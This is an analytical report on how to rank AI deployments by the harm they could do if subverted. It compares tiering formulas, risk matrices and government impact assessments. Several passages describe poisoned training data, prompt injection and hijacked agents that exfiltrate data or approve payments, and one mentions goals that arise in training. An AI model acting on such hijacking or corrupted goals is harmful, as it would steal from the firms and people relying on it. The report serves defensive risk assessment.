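The US has no equivalent list of critical AI suppliers. In August 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit, asked the president to designate the whole AI sector as critical infrastructure, a status that 16 sectors now have. The designation would give the sector a lead agency, incident reporting duties and common security standards.

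Americans for Responsible Innovation applies four tests from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. The sector must provide common functions, its disruption must be debilitating, existing rules must fail to manage its risks, and it must stand to gain from coordination. In 2024 the government declined to add space systems, because they were already part of many other sectors, and the bioeconomy, because its risks were not distinctive enough. The group argues that AI differs from both because no existing regime matches its risks, and because dependence on a few foundation models means that one compromise can spread to everything built on them.

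Former officials raise practical doubts in CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*. Matt Hayden, a former assistant secretary of homeland security, predicts that agencies would fight over which one leads. He adds that CISA's director can already add individual companies to existing sectors under a programme that began in July 2026. Bob Kolasky, who used to run CISA's risk management centre, says the 16 existing sectors function so differently that adding another and telling it to work like the others would not be enough. Both still expect the government to cover frontier models or their developers eventually.

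CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, had objected on different grounds before the proposal appeared. In GovCIO Media's *CISA is Evolving How it Defines Critical Infrastructure*, he describes AI as deriving from critical infrastructure, such as data centres and communications networks. This view accounts for attacks that take AI services offline but not for subversion, because a poisoned model can do great harm while every data centre runs normally.

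Andersen's stronger objection is that CISA should move away from whole sectors and concentrate on the particular systems whose compromise would do the most damage. Designating a sector doesn't rank anything inside it, and the proposed definition covers everything from chip factories to the platforms that deliver models to customers. A maker of specialised chips and the developer of a coding agent used in thousands of companies would have the same status. Under the proposal, the government would also identify systemically important entities within the sector and classify AI systems by use and potential impact, which partly addresses the objection. Those steps would produce a ranking, and they may matter more than the designation itself.

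### Whether a few strong models are safer than many weak ones

Spreading deployments across more models to reduce correlated failure could make matters worse. A large developer can afford security teams, careful data filtering and constant testing that 100 small ones cannot. In Kurakin and colleagues' prompt injection tests, the most robust model did far better than the open-weight ones.

If the 10,000 bookkeeping agents all use one well-defended model with a 0.1% chance of subversion each year, the expected loss is 0.001 × $200 million = $200,000 a year. If the firms are instead divided equally among 100 weaker models, each with a 5% chance of subversion a year, about five models fail each year. Each failure costs the model's 100 firms $2 million in total, so the expected loss is $10 million a year, 50 times as much. The advantage of using many models is that very large losses are less likely.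 If the models fail independently, annual losses would exceed $24 million less than once in 500 years, whereas subversion of the single model could cost $200 million at once.

Which arrangement is better depends partly on whether the firms, their insurers and the wider economy could survive the $200 million loss. It also depends on two assumptions that may not hold. The shared model's 0.1% chance of subversion may rise as more firms adopt it, because a model that 10,000 firms use is a more valuable target than one that 100 firms use. And the 100 models may not fail independently. Americans for Responsible Innovation notes that the leading companies' training data overlap substantially, so one set of poisoned web pages could reach several models at once. Two models from different developers may therefore offer less protection than two that fail independently.

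The argument for a few strong models is mainly about how likely a model is to be subverted, so it can help a firm choose a model but has little effect on where that model ranks by consequence. A well-defended model that runs in 10,000 firms still belongs near the top, because extra scrutiny there protects the most deployments at once. Firms can also keep the strong model and limit their dependence on it. For example, a bookkeeping agent could run on the shared model while a second model from another developer, or a fixed rule at the bank, checks each payment to a new account. To steal from every firm, an attacker would then have to defeat both the shared model and these checks.

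## Combining the scores into tiers

After scoring a deployment's severity, reach and autonomy, an assessor needs a rule for turning the scores into one tier. The usual choices are to average the scores, multiply them, combine them using weights, or use only the highest. These rules can rank the same systems quite differently.

Suppose a company scores three systems from 1 to 3. Two are the supervised treasury assistant and the unsupervised reminder agent from the section on autonomy. The third is a support agent that reads customers' emails and issues small refunds, with occasional checks. The weighted blend below gives severity half the weight and the other two scores a quarter each.

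| Deployment | Severity | Reach | Autonomy | Average | Product | Weighted blend | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treasury assistant | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 6 | 2.25 | 3 |
| Reminder agent | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 1.75 | 3 |
| Support agent | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 2 | 2 |

Averaging gives all three systems the same score. Multiplying puts the support agent first, because three middling scores have a larger product than a high, a middling and a low one. Taking the maximum puts the support agent last and ties the treasury assistant for first with the agent that sends reminders. Only the blend puts the treasury assistant alone in first place, and it does so because severity has half the weight. If autonomy had that half instead, the reminder agent would come first.

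### Letting the highest score decide

The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, which the Responsible AI Institute published in July 2026, scores an agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions. They include the actions it may take, the systems it reaches, how much of the organisation a failure could affect, whether its actions are reversible, how sensitive its data are and how long it remembers things. The scores then determine one of three tiers:

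- Low, if every score is 1 and the average is below 1.5.
- Medium, if the highest score is 2 or the average is at least 1.5.
- High, if any score is 3 or the agent works at the highest autonomy level, where the user only observes.

The average never changes the tier, because an average of 1.5 requires at least one score of 2 or 3, which already puts the agent in the medium or high tier. Apart from the autonomy level, the highest score alone determines the tier, much like the high-water mark in FIPS 199.

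ARC illustrates the method with seven typical agents:

| Agent type | Average | Highest scores | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous agent | 2.33 | 3 for autonomy, compounding effects, memory and data sensitivity | High |
| Tool-using agent | 2.08 | 3 for system reach and routes by which data can leave | High |
| Physical agent, such as a self-driving car | 1.92 | 3 for autonomy, action authority, blast radius and reversibility | High |
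| Decision support system | 1.42 | 3 for data sensitivity | High |
| Transaction agent | 1.25 | 2 for autonomy, memory and data sensitivity | Medium |
| Code autocomplete tool | 1.17 | 2 for memory and data sensitivity | Medium |
| Knowledge assistant | 1.17 | 2 for memory and data sensitivity | Medium |

ARC uses this rule because no number of low-risk properties should offset one high-risk property. The decision support system, for example, scores 1 or 2 on everything except data sensitivity, so an average would hide that it handles regulated medical or financial data. The rule suits a ranking of systems by the harm they could do if subverted, because a hijacker needs only one way to do damage.

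But four of the seven agents land in the high tier and none in the low tier. ARC elsewhere describes a code autocomplete tool as likely to be low-risk, but ARC's own scoring makes the tool medium-risk because it remembers the current session and sees confidential code. Of the 531,441 possible combinations of twelve scores from 1 to 3, one gives the low tier, 4,095 give the medium tier and the remaining 99.2% give the high tier. Real agents aren't spread evenly over these combinations, but if each dimension had an independent 10% chance of scoring 3, 72% of agents would still reach the high tier.

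The rule also gives every dimension equal weight. Memory that lasts between sessions scores 3, so a lunch-ordering assistant that remembers dietary preferences would share the top tier with a surgical robot. Lasting memory can help an attacker keep control of an agent, but it is a poor measure of how much harm the agent can do.

A single score that is too low can cause the opposite mistake. ARC describes transaction agents as executing purchases and payments, yet it gives its example a 1 for action authority, which the rubric defines as "read-only or advisory". The rubric reserves a 3 for full authority to execute transactions. Changing that score to 3 would move the agent from the medium tier to the high tier, although its average would rise only to 1.42, the same as the decision support system's. ARC says that medium is arguably the lowest suitable tier for a customer-facing transaction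 agent and that additional features could easily raise it, but an agent that can spend money shouldn't need additional features to reach the top tier.

### A weighted blend

Narayanan and Nagaraj, whose model of failures spreading between agents appeared in the previous section, also score each agent by itself. Their formula is:

R = 0.6 × (I × A) + 0.4 × T

I is impact, from 1 to 10. A is autonomy, from 1 (a person approves every action) to 5 (nobody reviews individual actions). T is the tool score, the sum of a weight for each tool: 0.5 for reading internal data, 1 for reading external data, 2.5 for making reversible changes and 5 for making irreversible ones. T cannot exceed 20, so the highest possible R is 38. An agent reaches the middle tier at an R of 15.2 and the top tier at 28.5.

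The cap on T prevents an agent from ranking highly just because it has many tools. Narayanan and Nagaraj give the example of an agent that indexes a company's logs and documents. Its 60 tools only read internal data, and it has an impact of 2 and an autonomy of 1. If the formula added the tool weights to I × A, the agent would score 32, ahead of an agent that values collateral (29). With the cap and the weights on the two terms, it scores 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 20 = 9.2, well inside the lowest tier.

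An agent with the lowest impact and autonomy scores stays in the same tier however many tools it has. The tool term contributes at most 0.4 × 20 = 8, and the agent's impact and autonomy add only 0.6, so its total cannot exceed 8.6. With different weights, this might not hold. If the cut-offs stayed at the same fractions of the maximum score, enough tools could change the agent's tier once the tool score had more than about 61% of the weight.

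The guarantee is sensible if the concern is damage, because a read-only agent can't change anything, but it is less sensible if the concern is theft. A hijacker who controls the indexing agent can search everything it reads, which may include contracts, customer records and passwords left in a log. The hijacker would need only one outbound channel, such as a link in a search result, to get the data out. Sixty read-only tools may therefore be more useful to a thief than one tool that changes a single file.

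Narayanan and Nagaraj's impact score could account for this, since they define it as the greatest potential harm from an incorrect or adversarially induced output. But they set the benchmark impact for read-only retrieval at 1. Even if an assessor raised the indexing agent's impact to 10, R would be 0.6 × 10 + 8 = 14, still in the lowest tier. Top-tier agents must pass adversarial prompt injection tests before release, while lowest-tier agents need only checks on the distribution of their outputs. So the indexing agent could go live without anyone testing whether a planted document can hijack it.

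The same limit applies to any agent with an autonomy of 1. The treasury assistant, with an impact of 10 and one tool that makes irreversible transfers, would score 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 = 8. That is below the indexing agent's 9.2, even though one false transfer could cost $20 million. Its impact score might be below 10, because the benchmark for 10 describes an agent that acts without human confirmation. Human approval would then lower the score twice, through I and through A, even if the approver agrees to nearly everything.

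The blend does spread agents across the tiers better than ARC does. In Narayanan and Nagaraj's invented inventory, four of the 17 agents are in the top tier, six in the middle and seven in the lowest. One way to keep this advantage would be to add an override that puts any agent with an impact of 9 or 10 in at least the middle tier, whatever its other scores.

### Multiplying the scores

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Capabilities-Based Risk Assessment (CBRA) for AI Systems* (2025) starts from a question that suits a ranking by consequence: what is the worst that could happen if a system makes a mistake or someone misuses it? The Alliance, an industry association, then multiplies four scores:

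System risk = criticality × autonomy × permission × impact

Criticality is how much the organisation depends on the system. Permission covers what the system can read, change, run or delegate. Impact is the greatest plausible harm in one adverse scenario. In the Alliance's examples, a tool that suggests marketing content scores 1 on every factor, for a total of 1. An agent that changes access rights in live systems scores 3, 2, 3 and 3. Those scores multiply to 54, although the Alliance prints 48.

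Multiplying the scores can hide an extreme one. The text-only IT assistant from an earlier section, whose commands a database administrator runs unchecked, might score 3 for impact but 1 for criticality, autonomy and permission, giving a product of 3. An agent that files meeting notes might score 2 on all four and get 16. The Delegation Risk Framework's *Attack Surface and Capability Metrics*, a third-party guide, describes the Alliance's scheme as scoring each factor from 1 to 4 and counting products up to 6 as low risk, 7 to 24 as medium and 25 or more as high. Under those cut-offs, a system with the maximum score of 4 for impact and 1 for everything else would be low-risk.

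The four factors also overlap. The Alliance tells assessors to judge impact given the system's permissions and autonomy, then multiplies the impact score by permission and autonomy, so both count twice. If the agent that changes access rights had to get approval for each change, its autonomy might fall from 2 to 1, which would halve its score to 27. The harm in the worst case might fall by far more than half if the approver checks carefully, or hardly at all if the approver accepts requests without reading them. The impact score alone is closer to blast radius than the product is.

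The Alliance recommends keeping all four scores beside the total, because two systems with the same total can have very different weaknesses. This is good advice, since it lets a reviewer notice the assistant's 3 for impact, but the ranking then depends on the reviewer's judgment rather than the formula.

Some of the Alliance's classifications seem to assume error rather than subversion. For example, it classifies an agent that sorts an inbox and drafts replies as low-risk if the agent is tightly sandboxed, because the user would probably notice a bad draft. But a hijacker would be more interested in the password-reset emails in that inbox than in the drafts.

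### A base score with an uplift for agents

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance, takes a different approach in its scoring system for agentic AI. Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, dates the current version to 19 March 2026. It scores individual vulnerabilities, starting from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a widely used rating of software flaws from 0 to 10. An uplift then closes part of the gap between the CVSS score and 10:

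Uplift = (10 − CVSS score) × (factor sum ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

Final score = (CVSS score + uplift) × mitigation factor

The factor sum adds the scores for ten characteristics of the agent, such as its autonomy, tools, memory, use of natural language and unpredictability. Each is scored 0, 0.5 or 1. The threat multiplier reflects whether attackers already exploit the flaw and is normally 0.97. The mitigation factor is 1 for weak defences, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones.

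In one of OWASP's ten worked examples, malware feeds false data to an agent that runs a water treatment plant, and the agent shuts down a city's water supply. The CVSS score is 6.9 and the factor sum is 7.5, so the uplift is 3.1 × 0.75 × 0.97 ≈ 2.3 and the final score is 9.2. An attack that uses a deepfake to extort a chief executive scores 9.3. OWASP tells users not to treat such small differences as meaningful, and both scores fall in its critical band (9.0 and above), so the system isn't much help in ranking these two outcomes by harm.

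The uplift pushes most scores towards the top. By CVSS score alone, three of the ten examples are critical, three high, three medium and one low. After the uplift, seven are critical and three are high. OWASP chose the examples to illustrate serious risks, but the largest increase, from 2.1 to 7.1, went to a minor one, in which an attacker gradually steers an assistant with no relevant tools into giving inaccurate answers. The assistant scores the full point for natural language, unpredictability and several other characteristics that have little to do with the size of the harm. Read-only tools score 0, so the agent with 60 of them would get no uplift for its access.

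Strong defences have an equally large effect in the other direction. They multiply the score by 0.67, which caps it at 6.7 out of 10, so a vulnerability with strong mitigations can't rank above medium. The water plant's score would fall to 6.1. OWASP requires evidence that such defences work under realistic conditions, and describes the 0.67 multiplier as provisional. But a ranking by harm if subverted should give credit only for limits that would survive a hijacking, such as a valve that the agent cannot close.

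OWASP scores each vulnerability separately, and a deployment usually has several. OWASP therefore leaves it to a committee to choose the deployment's tier, using the scores and the committee's own judgement.

### Tiers without a published formula

China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 grades risk by the setting in which people use a system, the system's level of intelligence and the scale of its use. TC260, which the Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls China's most influential AI standards body, released the framework in September 2025. According to *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standard-setting, there are five risk levels, the first three being low, moderate and considerable. SESEC names the three factors but gives no rule for combining them.

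Scale is the most useful of the three for ranking shared systems. A bookkeeping agent that could lose one firm $20,000 would look minor in ARC but could get a higher grade in China if 10,000 firms used it. Level of intelligence is a weaker guide to harm, since a simple model with authority to pay suppliers can still empty an account.

*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) uses four tiers based on consequence and recovery instead of scores. Critical systems can cause irreversible harm, high-tier systems can cause significant but recoverable harm, moderate systems have limited consequences, and low-tier systems produce output that people can easily verify. This scheme is simple and directly relevant to subversion. Its weakness is that it assigns typical uses to each tier. It rates scheduling as moderate, which would be wrong for the scheduling assistant that runs under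 a finance director's account. It also treats harm from code deployment as recoverable, but the harm from a backdoor in shipped code may not be.

### What arithmetic on scores can mean

The schemes that use formulas mostly do arithmetic on ordinal scores, which rank things without measuring the distance between them. A severity of 3 is worse than a severity of 2, but not necessarily 1.5 times as bad. If the company in the opening example had labelled its levels 1, 2 and 5 instead of 1, 2 and 3, the treasury assistant's product would rise from 6 to 10 (5 × 2 × 1), while the support agent's would still be 8. Their order would reverse even though neither system had changed. Averages and weighted blends have the same problem. OWASP acknowledges it and tells users never to average its scores.

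Taking the maximum avoids part of the problem, because relabelling every scale in the same way cannot change which system has the higher maximum. But this method still treats a 3 on one scale as being as serious as a 3 on another, which is why the reminder agent ties with the treasury assistant.

The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox made the best-known version of this criticism in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008). A risk matrix is a grid with likelihood along one side, severity along the other, and a rating such as low, medium or high in each cell. Cox showed that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards (for example, less than 10%). They can also give the higher rating to the smaller risk. When likelier events tend to do less harm, the matrix's rankings can be worse than chance.

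For example, suppose a matrix counts likelihoods above 50% as high and losses above €500,000 as high. One system has a 60% chance of losing €150,000, so the matrix rates it high on likelihood, low on severity and medium overall. Another has a 40% chance of losing €350,000, so it rates low on both and low overall. But the expected loss is €90,000 for the first system and €140,000 for the second. If most of the company's systems follow this pattern, the matrix will put most such pairs in the wrong order, whereas a coin toss would get about half of them right.

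Multiplying the scores or combining them in a matrix can be unreliable even if likelihood is not one of them. A sensible company lets harmless agents run freely and supervises powerful ones closely, so autonomy and impact are negatively correlated. Cox found such methods least reliable under this condition.

One reply is to give the numbers a fixed meaning. The accumulation formula from an earlier section does this by multiplying real quantities, which is valid, to get a sum of money. An assessor who prefers scores can use the base-10 logarithm of each quantity and should then add them. Forty payments an hour scores 1.6, $5,000 per payment scores 3.7 and six hours scores 0.8. The total of 6.1 corresponds to about $1.2 million, the same result as the formula gives. This works for money but is harder for harms such as lost trust or a breach of privacy.

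Another reply is that tiers need only be roughly right. A company that wants to separate trivial agents from dangerous ones may not care whether the dangerous ones are in perfect order. OWASP's advice to compare bands and ignore decimals reflects this. This reply is weaker near a cut-off, where a change in one score can decide whether an agent gets a full review.

Defenders of scoring can also cite *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), in which the psychologist Robyn Dawes found that even crude sums with equal weights often predicted outcomes better than expert judgement did. So an imperfect formula may rank systems better than a meeting in which the most confident person decides. But Dawes could compare the predictions with what later happened. Nobody has records of enough subverted AI deployments to check whether any of these formulas puts the most harmful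 ones first.

### Whether assessors agree

A ranking also loses its value if the tier depends on who fills in the form. ARC acknowledges that users may interpret its dimensions differently and offers detailed descriptions to reduce those differences, but it reports no test in which several people score the same agent. Narayanan and Nagaraj have the business owner set the impact score and the chief risk officer countersign it. The officer provides a second opinion, but only after seeing the owner's score.

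In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023) surveyed 196 users of CVSS, the rating system on which OWASP builds, and found that they rated several measures inconsistently for common types of vulnerability. In a follow-up with 59 participants, 68% changed their severity ratings for the same vulnerabilities. The study predates OWASP's current system, which uses a newer version of CVSS. But agents seem harder to rate than ordinary software flaws, since an assessor also has to judge qualities such as autonomy and opacity. About half of Waghmare and Sufi's reversibility ratings also changed on review.

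Disagreement between assessors matters most when the highest score sets the tier. Suppose an agent deserves no 3s, but an assessor has a 5% chance of wrongly giving one on each of ARC's twelve dimensions. The agent would land in the top tier 46% of the time. If the scores were averaged instead, one wrong 3 would move the result by only one or two twelfths of a point.

A company could test agreement by having several people independently score the same 20 or 30 agents. It should not rely on the percentage of matching tiers, because assessors who put nearly everything in the top tier will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

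κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose there are two tiers, and two assessors each put 80% of agents in the top one. They would agree on 68% of agents by chance (0.8² + 0.2²). If they agree on 75%, κ is (0.75 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.22, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

### Choosing between the two kinds of mistake

Averages, products and blends can leave a dangerous agent in a low tier because its other scores are low. A maximum rule prevents that but can fill the top tier with agents that don't belong there. If a company with 300 agents had the same proportions as ARC's examples, about 171 would be in the top tier. ARC recommends outside validation, continuous monitoring and possibly board approval for that tier. A board that has to approve 171 agents will probably give each one little thought, so the agent that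 most needs attention may get no more than before.

The Responsible AI Institute anticipates the complaint that ARC is too restrictive. The Institute replies that spotting high-risk properties early leads developers to build better safeguards, and that products developed without regard to governance will not survive stricter laws. These arguments may justify the burden on developers, but they do not help a company decide which of the 171 agents to examine first.

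Missing a dangerous agent is usually worse than overrating a safe one, because a company can correct an unnecessary review but may not be able to recover a stolen database. That favours a maximum rule, but only scores that measure harm should be able to put an agent in the top tier by themselves. A company could set separate thresholds for money, physical safety, private data and lost services, then use the highest tier that the agent's blast radius reaches on any of them. Autonomy would still count through the time to interruption, and memory would count if it let a hijack last longer, but neither would be enough to put a lunch-ordering assistant in the same tier as a surgical robot.

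The scale also needs to distinguish among the most harmful agents. ARC gives a score of 3 to every agent whose failure could affect the whole enterprise, whether the loss would be $1 million or $1 billion. If the company records the estimated loss beside the tier, it can review the agents with the largest losses first and continue for as long as its reviewers have time. It can also raise a threshold when too many agents cross it, as long as it records which agents drop out of the top tier.

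## Impact assessments and the questions they ask

Many organisations complete an impact assessment rather than design their own scoring rule. This is a structured questionnaire or review of a system's effects, usually completed before deployment. Some governments require one, and its result can determine which duties apply to the system. Organisations could use impact assessments to rank systems by the harm they could do if subverted, but only if assessors have to consider what a hijacker could do with each system.

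### Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment

Canadian federal departments must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment for automated systems that make or support administrative decisions. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* describes these as decisions that could affect legal rights, privileges or interests. Granting a benefit or refusing a permit would qualify. The Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires the senior official in charge of the programme to publish the results before the system goes live.

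The current questionnaire has 65 questions about risk, according to the Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*:

| Area | Questions | Maximum score | Examples of what officials report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | Public scrutiny, groups served, risk of exploitation |
| System | 9 | 17 | Capabilities, developer, who is accountable |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | Whether anyone can explain the outputs, whether the system learns in use |
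| Decision | 1 | 8 | Kind of decision, such as benefits or permits |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | Degree of automation, reversibility, effects on rights, health and income |
| Data | 16 | 55 | Personal information, security classification, links to other systems |

The points add up to a raw impact score, R, of at most 169. Another 41 questions cover mitigation, such as consulting affected groups, checking data for bias and keeping an audit trail. They give a mitigation score, M, of at most 77. Then:

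Current score = R, if M is below 80% of its maximum

Current score = 0.85 × R, if M is at least 80% of its maximum

The current score, as a percentage of the maximum raw score, sets the impact level. An appendix to the directive lists the duties at each level, of which these are the main ones:

| Level | Score | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| I, little to no impact | 0–25% | Publish a general explanation of common decisions |
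| II, moderate | 26–50% | Get a review from at least one outside expert, notify the public, explain each refusal |
| III, high | 51–75% | Have a person make the final decision, get approval from the head of the department |
| IV, very high | 76–100% | Have a person make the final decision, get reviews from two experts and approval from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

The deduction for mitigation can lower a system's level. A project with a raw score of 99, or 59% of the maximum, is at Level III. With 62 mitigation points, its score falls to about 84, just under 50%, which puts it at Level II. Most of the measures that earn those points are good practice, but few would limit what a hijacker could do with the system's access.

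Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA)* shows how answers to the questionnaire determine a system's impact level. It covers a prototype assistant that helps pay officers clear a backlog of old pay cases. The assistant summarises each case and recommends what to do, and an officer decides. The department used an earlier version of the questionnaire, for which the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat listed maximum scores of 126 for risk and 46 for mitigation.

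The assistant scored 8 points on the project questions: 3 for intense public scrutiny, 3 for serving vulnerable clients and 2 for needing new policy authority. It scored 15 on the impact questions, including 4 because its work requires judgement and 2 because its effects are "likely reversible". It scored another 31 on the data questions, including 4 each for using personal information, drawing on several sources, taking input from a connected device and linking to other IT systems. This made a raw score of 54. The department earned 37 of the 46 available mitigation points, just enough to reach the 80% needed for a 15% deduction. The deduction lowered the score to 0.85 × 54 ≈ 46, which is 37% of the maximum of 126 and falls in Level II. Without it, the score would have been 43%, also Level II.

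More than half the score came from the data questions, but none of them covered what the assistant could do in the systems it was linked to. The assistant would have scored the same 4 points for the link whether it could only look up a job title or could change every salary.

### High-impact AI in US agencies

US federal agencies follow M-25-21, a memo the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. It sets a single threshold for high-impact AI and uses no scores. A system is high-impact if its output "serves as a principal basis for decisions or actions" with a legal, material, binding or significant effect, according to Mondaq's *White House Memorandum Elaborates on Prior Executive Order*. ML Strategies' *OMB Issues New Guidance* (2025) lists civil rights, privacy, health, safety and access to housing, credit or jobs among the areas covered. Mondaq's *White House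 Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies* adds sensitive federal resources, and explains that the high-impact category replaced two earlier ones, for systems that affect rights and systems that affect safety.

An agency that uses high-impact AI must test it before deployment, monitor it, train the people who oversee it and give those affected a way to appeal. It must also complete an impact assessment, which, according to the National Law Review's summary, covers the system's purpose and expected benefit, the model's performance and the continuing effects of its use. Agencies had a year to document their compliance, and must stop or pause any high-impact use that does not comply. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement, for example if it would seriously impede critical operations, but the agency must publish the waiver and the reason for it.

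Agencies also publish a list of their AI uses every year. In December 2024, under the previous memo, they listed more than 1,700 uses and judged that 227 of them, about 13%, could affect rights or safety. Such systems all fall into a single category, so a tool that screens job applicants would have the same status as one that controls a dam. An agency can use the category to identify which systems need extra safeguards, but not to decide which to examine first.

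### Human rights assessments in Europe

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, offers a voluntary method called HUDERIA. Companies and public bodies can both use it. The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) tells them to judge each possible harm to human rights, democracy or the rule of law by four variables:

- Scale is how serious the harm would be.
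- Scope is how many people it would affect, and for how long.
- Reversibility is how far those people could return to their earlier situation or an equivalent one.
- Probability is how likely the harm is.

The first three make up severity. To help assessors judge scope, the Council of Europe gives examples ranging from a chatbot run by a charity with 60 employees to an identity platform covering more than 50 million people.

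HUDERIA has no formula for combining the variables, so users can choose a matrix, a calculation or a written rule. They use the result to decide how much further work to do, whom to consult, how to reduce the harm and whether to build the system at all. This flexibility lets a small charity use the method with few resources, but two organisations could give the same system different priorities without either making a mistake.

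Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires a fundamental rights impact assessment for some of the systems the Act classes as high-risk. The duty falls mainly on public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and firms that use AI to score people's credit or price life and health insurance. Before first using a system, they must describe how and how often they will use it, who is likely to be affected, what harm those people could suffer, how people will oversee the system, and what will happen if something goes wrong. They then send the results to a regulator. The assessment does not produce a score or change the system's legal class. Article 27 exempts AI used as a safety component in critical infrastructure, such as electricity supply, where subversion could do some of the greatest harm. Other parts of the Act still apply to those systems.

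ISO/IEC 42005:2025 is a general international standard for AI impact assessments, with voluntary guidance that any organisation can follow. The organisation documents the system, its intended uses, its data and the people it could affect, then considers the benefits, the harms and the possible effects of failure or misuse. The organisation sets its own scales and its own thresholds for further review.

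### Whether assessors have to consider subversion

None of these methods requires an assessor to work out fully what the system could do if an attacker or a corrupted model controlled it, though HUDERIA comes close.

| Method | Nearest question or requirement | What an assessor could still leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Canada's assessment | Is the system at "heightened risk of being an exploitation target for malicious actors"? | How much harm the exploitation would do |
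| M-25-21 | Is its output "a principal basis for decisions or actions" with significant effects? | Harm from access that has nothing to do with the intended output |
| HUDERIA | What opportunities does it give "malicious actors to breach, corrupt or misuse it"? | Harm that does not affect human rights, democracy or the rule of law |
| Article 27 | What are the "specific risks of harm" to the people affected? | Harm from access beyond the intended use |
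| ISO/IEC 42005 | What "reasonably foreseeable misuse" could occur? | Goals that arise in training, since no person is misusing the system |

Canada's yes-or-no question, in the Secretariat's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025), concerns how attractive the system is to an attacker, which is closer to likelihood than to consequence. The earlier draft in *Text changes to the AIA tool* would have had departments say whether the system could be a target. Almost any system could be, so adding "heightened risk" makes the answer more selective. But a department can now answer no for a system that few people would attack but that could do enormous damage.

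An early Canadian draft was much closer to a ranking by harm if subverted. The Government of Canada's *How should I implement an Automated Decision System?* defined Level IV partly by whether "compromise could reasonably be expected to cause serious to catastrophic harm". The current definition refers only to very high impact. Under the older wording, a department would have had to consider the harm a compromised system could cause before assigning the top level.

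The same HUDERIA question also covers what malicious exploitation, such as data poisoning, would mean for human rights, democracy and the rule of law. An assessor who answered it carefully would cover much of what subversion could do. Another question is about systems that act with little human control, and it includes a warning that supervision can be illusory when people rely too heavily on the output. Assessors also consider whether harm could accumulate when several systems with similar functions operate together, which partly addresses correlated failure. But all of these questions are optional, and assessors don't have to list the system's credentials before answering them.

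### Why the questions centre on decisions

These methods grew out of law and campaigns about how institutions treat people. Canada's questionnaire follows administrative law, which lets people demand reasons for government decisions and challenge them. HUDERIA takes its variables from established human rights practice. In the US, *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2026) traces both the Biden and Trump administrations' memos to a decade of advocacy by civil society, academia and industry. That advocacy led to the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which directly influenced the Biden memo.

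The questions are well suited to the harms that prompted them. Suppose a benefits system wrongly refuses disabled applicants more often than others. An assessor has a good chance of finding the problem if the assessment requires them to report whom the system serves, whether its training data represent those people, and how those people can appeal. A list of the system's permissions would not reveal the problem, because the system does the harm while using only the access it should have.

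Impact assessments are much worse at finding access that someone could misuse. The scheduling assistant that runs under a finance director's account makes no decision about anyone's rights, but a hijacker could use it to approve payments. In a Canadian department it would probably need no assessment, and in a US agency it would probably not count as high-impact. Article 27 would not cover it either. A company using HUDERIA might well stop after the first stage because it had found no likely effect on human rights.

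A separate security review can miss the same harm as these methods, even though it is a reasonable place to examine attacks. The Canadian guide on scope, for example, mentions a security assessment alongside the impact assessment, but a security review based on FIPS 199 would also rate the scheduling assistant low. Both reviews can be sound and still miss the payments, because the person assessing decisions may assume that security staff have checked the account when they may have checked only the data.

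### How well departments complete them

Canada publishes completed assessments, so outsiders can check the answers. Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* covers a model that sorts old unemployment insurance claims awaiting recalculation. It predicts whether a claimant's benefit rate would rise, fall or stay the same, and the department can close claims for which the model predicts no change. The model's raw score was 30 out of 126, or 24%, which is Level I.

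That level depended on one judgement, the department's answer that its clients were not particularly vulnerable, although they had claimed unemployment benefits. Public Services and Procurement Canada used the same version of the questionnaire and gave its clients, who were compensation officers and public servants with pay problems, 3 points for vulnerability. Another 3 points would have raised the claims model's score to 33, or 26%, which is Level II. The department would then have needed an expert review and a public notice.

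Other answers suggest that officials did not give every question separate thought. The same paragraph about reducing the backlog appears as the answer to six questions, including why the model would have little effect on people's rights and why it would have little effect on their equality and privacy. The department reported that the model connects to other IT systems, then earned a mitigation point for using information in a closed system with no such connections. It also reported having no process to grant, monitor and revoke access to the model, which would matter a great deal if someone tried to hijack it. The pay assistant's assessment gained 2 points of risk for a "moderate" effect on health and well-being, but the effect the department described was less stress for its staff.

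Levels from different years may not be comparable either. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for what appears to be the same claims model give a lower raw score (27) but a higher level (II). A score of 27 out of 126 is 21%, so the higher level would make sense only if that version of the questionnaire had a lower maximum score. The World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* confirms that the scoring method has changed over time.

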